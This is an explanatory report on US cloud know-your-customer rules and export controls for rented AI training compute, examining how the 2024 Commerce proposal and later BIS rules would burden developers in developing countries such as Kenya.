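# Cloud know-your-customer rules and foreign developers' access to rented training compute

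## How developers rent training compute, and why governments want to know who they are

Cloud know-your-customer rules require companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. They matter in artificial intelligence because training a model takes many specialised chips, and many developers rent these from a cloud company, often one in another country, instead of buying them. The best-known efforts are American, as are the largest cloud companies. The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2024. Its export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has since turned to export licensing. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies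 from China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

These measures mainly target hackers and Chinese AI companies, which are a small share of cloud customers. Other customers include latecomer developers, meaning organisations outside the leading AI countries that train their own models, usually on rented computing power ("compute"). A university group in Nairobi, for example, may have to prove its identity even if it poses no threat. How far the rules burden such developers, and whether the burden falls mostly on developing countries, depends on what developers rent, how regulators measure it and what each rule requires of customers.

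### What a developer rents, and from whom

The industry calls this kind of renting infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The provider owns and maintains the machines. The customer uses their processing, storage or networking remotely and supplies its own software and data. In software as a service, by contrast, the customer uses a finished program, such as an online word processor.

A developer training a model needs chips, generally graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations side by side. The chips working on one model constantly exchange results, so slow connections between them make them much less useful for training. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS asked for comments on a product design that would limit a set of up to 256 AI chips to one gigabyte per second of traffic with anything outside the set. The limit was meant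 to let the chips train small and medium-sized models but make them of little use for very large ones. Developers who rent chips usually pay by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour.

Three general-purpose cloud providers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, together held roughly two-thirds of the cloud market in early 2023, according to *Response to October 17 2023 AC/S IFR Request for Public Comment* (2024) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Specialist GPU clouds, such as CoreWeave in the United States and Nebius in the Netherlands, rent out little besides AI chips. Resellers open an account with a large provider and sell the capacity on. The company that owns the machines may never deal with a developer that buys from a reseller, or learn its name.

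The most obvious reason to rent is cost. A modest training run might use 256 chips for nine and a half days, or about 58,000 chip-hours. At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $175,000. Buying the chips at an illustrative $30,000 each would cost $7.7 million, not including the building, electricity supply, cooling and engineers. Purchased chips also become outdated. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that recent generations stayed in use for training leading models for about four years, while the chipmaker Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year. If a firm trained only one or two models a year, its chips would sit idle most of the time.

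Developers in many countries rent abroad because no domestic provider has a large GPU cluster. Where the United States requires a licence to import the chips, renting them in a third country has also been a way to avoid the wait for a licence. Neither reason applies everywhere. CSET noted that Yotta, an Indian cloud company, had ordered 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for delivery by July 2024 and planned to order another 16,000, which gave Indian developers the prospect of renting at home.

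### Measuring a training run and measuring a stock of chips

Regulators rarely want to examine every customer who rents a single chip, so they set thresholds, which they can base on two quite different quantities.

One is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 2.5 by 1.2. A common rule of thumb estimates the FLOP in a training run as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 per cent of its peak, would need about 58,000 hours for this run, which is the $175,000 one described above.

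The other is the power of the chips. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export controls, is roughly a chip's operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. Bit length is the amount of memory each number takes up. IFP explained that shorter numbers make calculation faster but cause more errors. Multiplying by bit length offsets the gain in speed. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 either way. That is almost ten times the current export-control threshold, according to IFP.

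Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of many chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), the November 2026 rule sets its limit at 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s.

A threshold on the compute used in a training run and a threshold on a stock of chips can classify the same customers in opposite ways. A developer that rents 3,000 H100s for one day has chips totaling about 47 million TPP, about four times the limit in the November 2026 rule, but at the working speed assumed above it performs only about 10²³ FLOP. A developer that rents 500 H100s for two years stays well below that limit but performs more than a hundred times as much arithmetic.

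Providers also need different information to apply the two thresholds. A provider can count the chips it has assigned to a customer from its own records. To apply a limit on training runs, it has to find out that the customer is training a model and then add up the computing work over weeks or months. In 2023, BIS asked providers how they would identify a customer that was developing a large model. CSET answered that a compute threshold was imperfect but probably the best test available. A low threshold would flag more models than anyone could review, while a high one would miss smaller models with worrying abilities. A determined developer might also split its work among several providers so that none of them saw the total.

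### What a know-your-customer check involves

A know-your-customer (KYC) check, which banks have used for decades, is a provider's procedure for identifying a customer and verifying that identity. The provider collects a name, an address and a means of payment, and compares them with documents or public registers. If the customer is a company, the provider also identifies who owns or controls it. The provider may repeat these checks while the account stays open.

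When the Commerce Department consulted on identity checks in 2021, it learned that cloud providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reported this in a January 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), and explained why it wanted providers to collect more. Foreign hackers had used rented American servers for espionage and data theft, and after an attack they could quickly move to other servers under a new registration. Those who rented through foreign resellers were even harder to trace, because the reseller might keep no identity records that investigators could demand. By 2024, BIS was also worried that foreign hackers might rent enough chips to train AI models that would assist or automate their attacks.

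Export controls are a separate motive. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and extending the restriction to rented chips depends on knowing which customers are Chinese. CSET pointed out that such controls could work only as well as the providers' KYC practices, since Chinese customers might disguise their location or identity.

An email address and a credit card don't establish who is renting compute. They are even less useful for applying a headquarters test, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is based, regardless of where the company operates. A provider in Singapore with a customer in Singapore would have to trace the customer's ownership upward, perhaps through several countries. BIS included such a test in its 2023 chip controls and, in the same document, asked the public whether companies could get the information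 needed to apply it.

### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

BIS had long given chip sellers KYC guidance, including a list of "red flags" that should make an exporter stop and ask questions. Companies that rented out the same chips had no comparable duty, because BIS did not regard providing cloud computing as an export.

In October 2008 an unnamed company asked BIS how the export regulations applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that a provider of computing capacity does not ship or transmit commodities, software or technology to the user, so the service falls outside the regulations. If the user then sends the results of its calculations abroad, the provider is not the exporter, because the user gets the main benefit of the transfer. A provider therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

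Under BIS's conditions, a provider that sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical manuals would be exporting them. An American provider also needed a licence if it knew, or was aware of a high probability, that its service would directly assist certain missile programmes or work on chemical or biological weapons. But a provider that had no idea what its customers were running, which the company said was normal, was unlikely to meet that knowledge test. Sanctions administered by the Treasury Department applied separately.

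Two later letters built on the first. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) recounts that in 2011 BIS said providers did not need licences for foreign IT staff who could see controlled data on their networks. BIS (2014) then said that letting customers use software in the cloud without downloading it was not an export either. BIS wrote all three letters in answer to particular companies about particular facts, and Latham & Watkins stress that it never meant them as a complete set of rules. Even so, Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring, wrote in January 2026 that cloud companies had built their compliance work on this understanding of the rules for nearly twenty years.

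The distinction between exporting a chip and renting it out makes sense if the concern is control of the chip itself. A seller loses control of a chip shipped to Shanghai, whereas the owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer's access. The distinction makes less sense if the concern is what the chip produces, because a customer who has finished training can download the model and end the rental. This gap became obvious after 2022, when Chinese companies could not receive the most advanced chips but could generally use them remotely in the United States and in other countries where no licence requirement applied.

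BIS could not easily close the gap by regulating the service. Its existing powers over services covered only "US persons", which includes American companies, citizens and permanent residents, and anyone in the United States. As CSET observed, a foreign provider could avoid regulation by keeping US persons out of the sale. The November 2026 rule instead applies its licence requirement to the chips.

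### Screening, delay and denial

Screening requires a developer that wants to rent compute to prove its identity. This may take an afternoon for a company with a registered office and audited accounts, but it could take much longer for an informal research group or a firm in a country with incomplete company registers.

Delay means waiting for permission, typically while BIS considers a licence application. In 2023, BIS estimated that submitting its standard application form takes 29.4 minutes, not counting the wait for a decision. The wait is the main problem for a developer, which may have reserved a cluster for a fixed period or have staff who can't train models in the meantime. Latham & Watkins advised cloud users to plan for temporarily losing access while an application is pending.

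The government may deny a developer access, or a provider may refuse a small foreign customer because it decides the customer is not worth the cost of checking.

The effect of a licence requirement depends heavily on how officials review applications. Under the controls on buying chips in force in January 2024, an Indian company needed no licence. A company in the United Arab Emirates needed one, but BIS reviewed such applications under a "presumption of approval", so the likely burden was delay. If that company had a Chinese parent, BIS applied a "presumption of denial".

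### What counts as a developing country

There is no single list of developing countries. The World Bank sorts economies by national income per person into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high income, and many writers call every economy below high income "developing". Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) declare for themselves whether they are developing, regardless of income, although other members can object when a country claims the special treatment that goes with the label.

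The two approaches can classify the countries that matter here differently. The United Arab Emirates is high-income by the World Bank's measure but calls itself developing at the WTO. India is developing by both. The World Bank's July 2025 classification put China in the upper-middle-income group, only a few hundred dollars per person short of high income. In September 2025, China's government said it would seek no new special treatment in WTO negotiations, but it continued to call China a developing country.

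Whether China counts as a developing country affects the answer to the central question more than any other choice. The harshest US measures depend on whether a country is in Country Group D:5, the US export-control list of countries under an arms embargo. The group includes China and some of the poorest states, such as Somalia and the Central African Republic, where hardly anyone trains large models. If China counts as developing, refusals fall overwhelmingly on developers from a developing country. Without China, few developers from developing countries face refusal, and the question becomes one of screening and delay in places like India, Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya.

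## The 2024 US proposal: identity checks and reports on training runs

The rule that the Commerce Department proposed on 29 January 2024 would have required American cloud companies to check the identity of every foreign customer, including someone trying out a single server for free. It would also have required them to tell the department whenever a foreign customer trained a very large AI model. The rule was still a proposal more than a year later, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

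### Two executive orders with different aims

The identity checks go back to *Executive Order 13984*, which President Trump signed in 2021 on the last full day of his first term. The order dealt with foreign hackers and did not mention AI. It gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtained an account, but the department took three years. The order set no minimum account size. It defined an account as any formal business relationship for providing IaaS, and its definition of IaaS included free trials.

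The requirement to report training runs comes from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's broad order on AI of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order told the department to propose rules requiring providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It also extended the identity checks to customers of foreign resellers. An article in Lawfare, an online magazine on national security law, said such rules were meant to show who is training the most powerful AI systems.

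BIS proposed a single rule to implement both orders. BSA (2024), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, asked for separate rules because one order was about the misuse of cloud services and the other about managing their legitimate use to train AI. A small foreign developer would have been subject only to the identity check, which applied whether or not the customer was training a model.

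### Which customers the proposal covered

The proposal covered US persons that offer IaaS, including their foreign branches, because a branch is legally part of the company. BIS proposed to leave out foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies, after commenters argued that including them would go beyond the 2021 order. The proposal also excluded wholly foreign providers. If a start-up in Nairobi wants to rent 64 H100 chips to train a language model, whether the proposal applies therefore depends partly on which company signs the contract to supply them.

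Excluding subsidiaries could have created a large gap, since American cloud companies often sign up customers abroad through them. But the proposal left open whether a subsidiary that sells its parent's capacity would count as a foreign reseller, in which case the same checks would apply. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), two analysts at CSET, pointed out that hackers could move to foreign providers with weaker checks. Honest developers who disliked the paperwork could do the same if a foreign provider had the chips they needed.

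The proposal exempted US persons from the identity checks. Anyone located in the United States counted as a US person, so a Kenyan student in Boston could have rented chips without a check. A company registered in Delaware was also a US person, and many foreign start-ups register a parent company there because investors prefer it. Registering there would not have exempted the Nairobi start-up, because all of a company's beneficial owners, the individuals who own or control it, also had to be US persons. BSA argued that providers would in practice have to check all their customers to find out which were foreign.

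The start-up might also have faced a check well before it rented any AI chips. BIS interpreted IaaS to include content delivery networks, which store copies of a website close to its visitors, and proxy services, which pass internet traffic through another machine. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, said the definition would cover everyday products such as cloud storage and blogging platforms.

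### What the start-up would have to prove

If the start-up signs with an American provider, the provider would follow its Customer Identification Program (CIP), a written procedure that the proposal would require every provider to have. BIS set minimum requirements and let each provider decide the rest based on its size, products and risks, so two providers could treat the same start-up differently.

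Before opening the account, the provider has to obtain the start-up's business name, any other names it has used, its email address, telephone number and means of payment, such as a credit card number or a cryptocurrency wallet. It also has to obtain the start-up's principal place of business, its country of registration and the places from which it will use the service. Once the account is open, the provider records the internet (IP) addresses from which the start-up uses or manages it, with the date and time of each access. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington, called these requirements "exacting and specific" (CDT 2024). BSA objected to asking where the customer will use the service, because a customer may use one cloud account from dozens of places at once.

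The 2021 order had also called for a national identification number. After public comments, BIS dropped it because it concluded that checking these numbers would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. That would have helped customers from countries where many people have no such number. But the proposal would have required individuals to give a residential or business street address, and the only alternative was a box number at an Army or Fleet Post Office, which serve the US military. Many Kenyans receive their post at an ordinary post office box, and many homes there have no street address. A founder living in such a home could perhaps have given an office address, but one who also worked there would have had no obvious way to comply.

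The provider collects the same information about the start-up's beneficial owners. The proposal counted any individual who owned or controlled at least 25 per cent of the company or exercised "substantial control" over it, regardless of their stake. If two founders hold 40 per cent each and an investor holds 20 per cent, the founders are beneficial owners and the investor normally isn't. A hired chief executive with no shares is probably a beneficial owner too. If five founders hold 20 per cent each, the provider has to work out which of them have substantial control.

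A university research group has no shareholders, so the outcome would depend entirely on the meaning of "substantial control", on which BIS asked for comments. Customers would also have to tell the provider when they added beneficial owners. If the start-up sold a 30 per cent stake to a new investor, it could face another check in the middle of a training run.

The provider then has to verify the information well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer and the beneficial owners are. It can use documents, other methods or both. BIS did not prescribe particular ones, so a provider might ask for a passport and a certificate of incorporation, or compare the start-up's answers with a commercial database. This flexibility helps a customer who lacks a particular document, but it helps less if the database has little information on Kenyan companies. BSA warned that staff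 would have to assess documents in different languages by hand, which would be hard for large numbers of customers.

The burden for most customers would have been screening. BIS estimated that identifying a customer, verifying the details and keeping the records would take an employee 20 minutes on average. The customer could wait much longer, because the provider would have had to finish verification before opening the account. BSA expected this to drive customers to foreign providers that would let them start at once, and asked BIS to allow access during verification. BIS had raised the same question, and its draft was somewhat inconsistent, since it required verification first but also told providers to set terms for customers who used an account before verification was complete.

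The provider would have to keep the start-up's information, with a record of how it verified the identity and resolved any discrepancies, for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The provider would not routinely send these records to the government, but BIS wanted investigators to be able to obtain them if they later suspected an account was involved in an attack. BSA proposed a maximum of 90 days, arguing that stored identity records are a target for hackers.

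### When the check fails

A CIP would also have to set rules for customers whose identity the provider could not verify: when to refuse an account, what the customer could do while the provider kept trying to verify their identity, and when to close the account. The start-up might, for example, get limited permissions or closer monitoring for a few weeks.

BIS recognised that some legitimate customers would fail the identity check, so it required each provider's customer identification program to include some form of redress for them and for people whose details someone else had used. But the proposal set no deadline for redress and gave customers no appeal to BIS, so the company that had refused a customer would also be the one to reconsider.

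Each year a cloud provider would report to BIS how many foreign customers it had been unable to verify, when it would close their accounts and how it would stop them from opening new ones. A start-up that failed the identity check because of a missing document might therefore have found it harder to try again with the same provider.

Penalties gave providers a further reason to be cautious. A company that broke the rules could face a civil fine of $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The proposal had no penalty for turning away a legitimate customer. A provider with doubts about a small foreign account would have had little to gain by keeping it, and might well have refused service without an official order.

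BIS could exempt a provider from the identity checks if it ran an approved programme for detecting and preventing abuse of its services. In deciding, BIS would consider factors such as voluntary cooperation with law enforcement. An exempt provider would look for suspicious details and unusual activity instead of following a CIP. This might have spared the start-up most of the paperwork, but it would not necessarily have made access easier. BIS's suggested responses to suspicious signs included rejecting new accounts and accepting only certain trusted methods of payment. A Kenyan customer who normally pays by mobile phone could have trouble meeting such a payment requirement. BSA supported the exemption but complained that BIS had set no timetable for deciding on applications and no procedure for appealing refusals.

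### Buying through a foreign reseller

If the start-up instead bought from a Kenyan reseller that accepts local currency and offers local support, it would still face the check. An American provider could supply a foreign reseller only if the reseller had a written CIP that met the same minimum standards, so the reseller would ask for the same information, verify the same owners and keep similar records.

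The American provider would be responsible for its foreign resellers' compliance. It would have to give BIS a list of them, report on each one's CIP every year and supply a copy of the CIP within ten days of a request from BIS. *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), an analysis by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that enforcement against resellers would rest entirely with the provider. BIS could not estimate how many resellers there were, because providers treat the number as confidential business information.

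A provider would have to take steps to close a reseller's account if it received evidence that the reseller had no working CIP or was not making good-faith efforts to prevent cyberattacks. It would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, or if continuing would otherwise increase the risk of misuse. BSA objected that providers cannot see inside a reseller's systems or judge its good faith.

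The start-up could therefore pass every check and still lose access halfway through a training run because the provider cut off its reseller. The proposal gave a reseller's customers no right to advance notice or to move their accounts to the American provider. If the start-up had saved its work, it could continue elsewhere, but only after another identity check and possibly a wait for chips.

Providers would also have had some reason to drop resellers that brought in little business, since each one added yearly paperwork and legal risk. BIS could have exempted individual resellers with good anti-abuse programmes, but small resellers would have been less able to build them. If providers had dropped small resellers, developers in small markets could have lost their nearest seller even when nobody suspected either of wrongdoing.

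### What would trigger a report on a training run

The other half of the proposal would have required providers to report to BIS when they had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. Knowledge had the same broad meaning as in export controls, and BIS could have inferred it if a provider had deliberately avoided the facts. The start-up's Swahili model would have been far too small to require a report.

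Under BIS's 2009 advice on the export rules, providers were fairly safe if they knew nothing about their customers' work. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to tell BIS each year what tools they used to detect large training runs. BSA replied that providers have no technical way to tell what a customer is using a large amount of compute for. A foreign institute running a very large climate simulation could therefore look much like an AI developer.

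BIS gave several examples of transactions that a company would have to report. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a large enough model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one partly by giving it credits for cloud computing, and has reason to believe the foreign company will use them to train such a model. A project could also become reportable after it had begun, if changes to the training or new findings about the model showed that the model would meet the definition.

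The definition was vague. It covered any model that qualified as a "dual-use foundation model" under Executive Order 14110, meaning a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose serious security risks. It also covered models with other "technical parameters of concern". Both kinds had to be capable of helping with cyberattacks or related activities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or spreading disinformation. BIS would set the exact technical conditions later in an interpretive rule, which an American agency can usually issue without consulting the public. *Can BIS Control the Cloud*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, called the definition "somewhat circular and hard-to-pin-down".

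Feldgoise and Dohmen thought the capability condition would exclude very few models. By their reading, any model that could write code might qualify, and most of the latest language models could do so. The number of foreign developers who had to be reported would therefore depend mainly on the size threshold.

### The interim threshold

Until the department set its own conditions, Executive Order 14110 supplied a two-part test. According to the text in the Federal Register, a training run had to require more than 10²⁶ operations and take place on a cluster in a single data centre with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second.

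A training run of 10²⁶ operations would require about 1,200 times as much computation as the $175,000 run described earlier. At the same working speed and price, it would take about 69 million H100-hours and cost about $208 million. A cluster would need about 100,000 H100s to meet the speed condition if 16-bit operations are counted, or half as many if 8-bit operations are counted. The order did not specify which to count.

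The cluster condition made the test narrower than the 10²⁶ threshold alone. A developer that used 20,000 H100s for about five months would exceed 10²⁶ operations, but a cluster of that size would have at most two-fifths of the required speed. The provider would therefore not have to report the run under the interim test, unless the chips belonged to a larger cluster and the department counted all of it. The same order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but this applied only to reports that developers had to make themselves, so a foreign laboratory training such a model at that size in an American cloud would not have met the interim test for cloud reports.

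The department could change the conditions, including the interim figure, whenever it considered this necessary. BSA suggested applying the reporting requirement only to customers with access to a defined amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations. A fixed number would have let a latecomer developer know in advance whether a project was reportable.

### A notice, with no request for permission

The report would include the information from the identity check and the name of the ultimate beneficial owner. It would also include the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and details of training practices, including the hardware. BIS also wanted to know how the developer protected its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and whether anyone had gained unauthorised access to weights or source code in the previous four years.

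A provider would often have had to get these details from the customer. BSA said providers frequently lacked this information, and wanted any reporting duty to fall directly on customers. It also argued that the reports appeared to conflict with the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that restricts when providers may give customer records to the government. CDT also insisted that any compulsory disclosure had to comply with that law. For the few foreign developers above the threshold, the report would have been a second, more intrusive round of screening, with the results going to the US government.

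The provider would have to file the report within 15 days of the transaction or of learning that the transaction was reportable. A foreign reseller would have 15 days to report to its American provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. If BIS had further questions, the provider would have 15 days to answer them. If a reseller failed to report and did not correct the failure, the provider would have to suspend service to the reseller until the reseller gave adequate assurances of future compliance.

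The proposal did not require the developer to wait for BIS to respond to the report. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29 days. If the provider signed the contract on the day training began, the report could arrive halfway through the run. If a reseller was involved, the developer might finish before BIS learned of the run. The reporting requirement by itself would therefore not have delayed or blocked training, although BIS would have had separate powers to review transactions and to restrict the accounts of people it linked to cyberattacks.

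Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but advised BIS to delay the reports until allied governments had agreed to similar ones. They expected allies to worry about their developers' intellectual property and privacy, and thought some developers would move to foreign clouds to avoid reporting. They also criticised BIS for failing to explain why it wanted to monitor the training of models when so much of the harm depends on how people use them. Criminals had already used Llama 2 in cyberattacks, and because Meta had released the model for anyone to download, they had no training run for a cloud provider to report.

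## The 2024 US proposal: country-wide restrictions, costs and what became of it

The identity checks would have left cloud providers to decide which customers to refuse. The 2024 proposal also contained "special measures", which would have let the Commerce Secretary order American providers to cut off a particular foreign person or everyone in a foreign country. These measures came from the Trump administration's 2021 order on foreign hackers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) set out when and how the Secretary could use them.

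### Cutting off a person or a whole country

The narrower measure applied to a person or company that repeatedly rented American cloud services for hacking. It could also apply to a foreign reseller if hackers kept using its services. The draft did not require the reseller to have known about the hacking, so honest customers could have lost their supplier because of what other customers did.

Under the country-wide measure, the Secretary could have prohibited or set conditions on accounts held by any foreign person in a country where a "significant number" of people supplied hackers with American cloud services. The measure could also have covered a single region or territory. BIS did not say what number was significant. It was also unclear whether a country qualified if its hackers rented directly from American providers, because the draft listed direct rental as a ground for acting but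 mentioned only resale when describing the country-wide measure.

If the Secretary had prohibited accounts in Kenya, the Nairobi start-up that wanted to rent 64 H100s would have lost access to American providers even after passing every identity check. A Kenyan reseller would also have lost its account, along with any customers it had in Uganda. The start-up could still have turned to a European cloud company, or perhaps to a foreign subsidiary of an American one, because the proposal treated neither as a US provider.

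The start-up would have had some warning, because providers did not need to act until 180 days after the decision, more than enough time for a training run of nine and a half days. However, the proposal's introduction said that a decision would take effect 30 days after publication. A measure would lapse 365 days after the decision unless the Secretary extended it, so a provider that waited the full 180 days might have had to enforce it for only about six months.

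The draft required the Secretary to consult other departments, including State, Defense and Justice, before acting. The decision had to be in writing and unclassified, but there was no procedure for customers in the country to object beforehand or appeal afterwards.

For a country, BIS proposed that the Secretary consider whether hackers had obtained American cloud services from sellers there, how much hacking came from there, whether the country had a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, and how easily American officials had obtained information there in the past. The Secretary would also have considered, for resellers only, how much legitimate business used their services and whether a milder step would be enough. The Secretary would have weighed the harm to a country's legitimate businesses only later, when choosing a measure.

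### Legal assistance treaties and poorer countries

In a mutual legal assistance treaty, two countries agree to collect evidence for each other's criminal investigations. American investigators can use such a treaty to ask a foreign government to obtain a local reseller's customer records. If there is no treaty, they usually depend on slower requests between courts or on goodwill.

The United States has these treaties with every member of the European Union, with Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and with several large developing countries, including India, Brazil and Egypt. In sub-Saharan Africa, only Nigeria and South Africa have one, and no country in the World Bank's low-income group does. Kenya, Ghana, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Indonesia have none either. Some rich countries also lack a full treaty. Saudi Arabia has none, and Singapore has only a narrow agreement on drug crime.

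The treaty criterion would therefore have counted against poorer countries more often than richer ones, for reasons that may have nothing to do with hacking. Its effect would probably have been small, because it was one factor among several and BIS gave none of them a fixed weight. Russia has had a treaty since 2002, but that would hardly have protected Russian customers if the Secretary had also considered how much hacking comes from Russia. Voci (2024), vice president for cyber policy at the US Chamber of Commerce, named hackers linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as the most likely to evade identity checks. Kenya would have been at risk mainly if its resellers had become popular with hackers. The lack of a treaty could then have been decisive, because American investigators would have struggled to get the resellers' records.

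### The costs that BIS counted

BIS estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 American firms and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The high cost estimate is more than 600 times the low one, partly because BIS did not know how many companies resold cloud services. The low estimate covered 25 main providers and no American resellers, while the high one added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although BIS thought most of them probably did not sell cloud services. The cost per firm averages about $11,000 a year in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high one.

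Some of the smaller figures were also questionable. BIS put the government's cost of reviewing 500 notifications at $409,200, but the staff numbers, hours and wages it listed multiply to about $1.02 million. It expected a report on a training run to take a provider 20 minutes on average, which seems low given how much detail the report had to contain.

At an illustrative $120 an hour, the 20-minute identity check would cost $40 per customer. That hardly matters to a provider that expects to earn $175,000 from a training run, but a customer renting a $10-a-month server would have to stay for four months to cover it. Banks have often dropped customers who cost too much to check.

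BIS acknowledged that foreign resellers would have to pay to learn the rules and to write and run their own identification programmes, but it did not estimate these costs. It estimated that an American provider would need about three weeks of a manager's time and ten hours of a lawyer's to teach its foreign resellers, and that writing a programme would take a manager about two weeks. A small reseller in Nairobi that needed the same two weeks would have had far fewer customers than Amazon to spread the cost over. BIS proposed to let American resellers save time by adopting their provider's programme, but did not expressly offer this to foreign resellers.

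BIS's seven categories of cost all covered work done by American firms, such as setting up the checks and filing yearly paperwork. They left out costs to foreign customers, such as the time a founder might spend collecting and translating documents, the cost of losing a reserved cluster during a delay, and the value of a project abandoned after a refusal. This was normal practice, since American agencies generally assess regulations by their effects on people in the United States. But the estimate is of little use for judging the burden on latecomer developers, and the full cost could have exceeded $171.7 million.

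### An exemption that suited large providers

To be exempt from the identity checks, a provider would have needed a written anti-abuse plan, which the draft called an "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program". A senior manager or the board would have had to approve the plan, and the provider would have had to train staff, supervise its resellers and keep the plan up to date. In judging an application, the Secretary would also have considered whether the provider took part in an industry consortium for sharing threat data.

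Large cloud companies already have security teams that do much of this work. Voci noted that small providers often can't afford tools for analysing activity logs or preventing fraud. The consortium was supposed to offer them tools and expertise, but they would still have had to run their own programme. The exemption would therefore probably have gone mainly to the largest providers. A Kenyan start-up might have avoided the identity check if it could buy directly from one of them, but would probably still have faced it if it bought from a small local reseller.

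An exemption would not have removed the duty to report large training runs. The Secretary could also have revoked it at any time, including to impose special measures, so it would not have protected customers from a country-wide ban. Voci supported the programme but wanted written reasons for refusals and a right of appeal. He also asked BIS not to require identity checks while an application was pending, and to give providers at least two years after a decision to introduce them.

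The draft also allowed the Secretary to exempt particular types of account or customer. An exemption for university accounts or small GPU rentals would have helped latecomer developers more directly than one for large providers. However, only the provider could apply, so a university could not have requested an exemption itself.

### Objections and support in the 2024 comments

Trade associations were mostly hostile in their comments, which were due in April 2024. i2Coalition, whose members include many small internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" and predicted that the proposal would harm users' privacy and ultimately national security. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, supported the aim of keeping hackers off American clouds, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued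 that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

Voci made the most serious objection, that identity checks depend on hackers telling the truth about themselves. Capable groups use false identities, prepaid cards and stolen login details, and can pass for American customers, whom the proposal exempted. They also work quickly. The security company CrowdStrike, which Voci cited, found that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to move beyond the first system they broke into. He wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order and concentrate on detecting abuse.

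If Voci was right, the burden would have fallen mainly on honest customers. A small developer with unusual documents could have failed a check that a hacker using a stolen American identity would have passed.

Voci also rejected the comparison with banks, which follow international standards for identifying customers. Foreign cloud companies generally don't verify identities, so customers who disliked the American checks could go elsewhere. He was particularly worried about Chinese cloud companies, which he said were selling below cost in emerging markets. His argument served the interests of the Chamber's members, who include large cloud companies, and he didn't estimate how many customers would leave. Still, it suggests that some latecomer developers would have had alternatives, at least for work that didn't need the most advanced chips.

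On the other side, Feldgoise and Dohmen, the CSET analysts, called the identity checks "an important step" towards dealing with a pressing security risk, despite their limitations. Even if the checks failed to stop the most capable hackers, they could help investigators after an attack, because a payment record or an IP address may provide a lead even when the name is false. They would also slow down hackers who move from one account to another, who would have to pass a new check each time. The 21 comments BIS received when it first consulted on the idea in 2021 generally supported verifying all prospective customers, and some opposed any exemptions.

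Neither side had much evidence. BIS could not quantify the benefits, and the Chamber knew of no study comparing identity checks across the cloud industry. I2Coalition, ITIF, the Chamber and CSET are all based in the United States, and the Chamber discussed foreign customers mainly as business that American companies might lose.

Voci suggested two ways to narrow the checks, which would have affected latecomers very differently. The first was to check only customers from "countries of concern", which would presumably have spared the Nairobi start-up. The second was to exempt countries with close security or trade ties to the United States. This would have spared customers in Germany, a NATO member, and in India, which belongs to the Quad security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. Kenyan and Nigerian customers would still have faced checks. Voci also asked BIS to consider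 whether a country had a legal assistance agreement or had joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Considering the convention would have helped Ghana and Senegal, which have joined it but have no legal assistance treaty with the United States.

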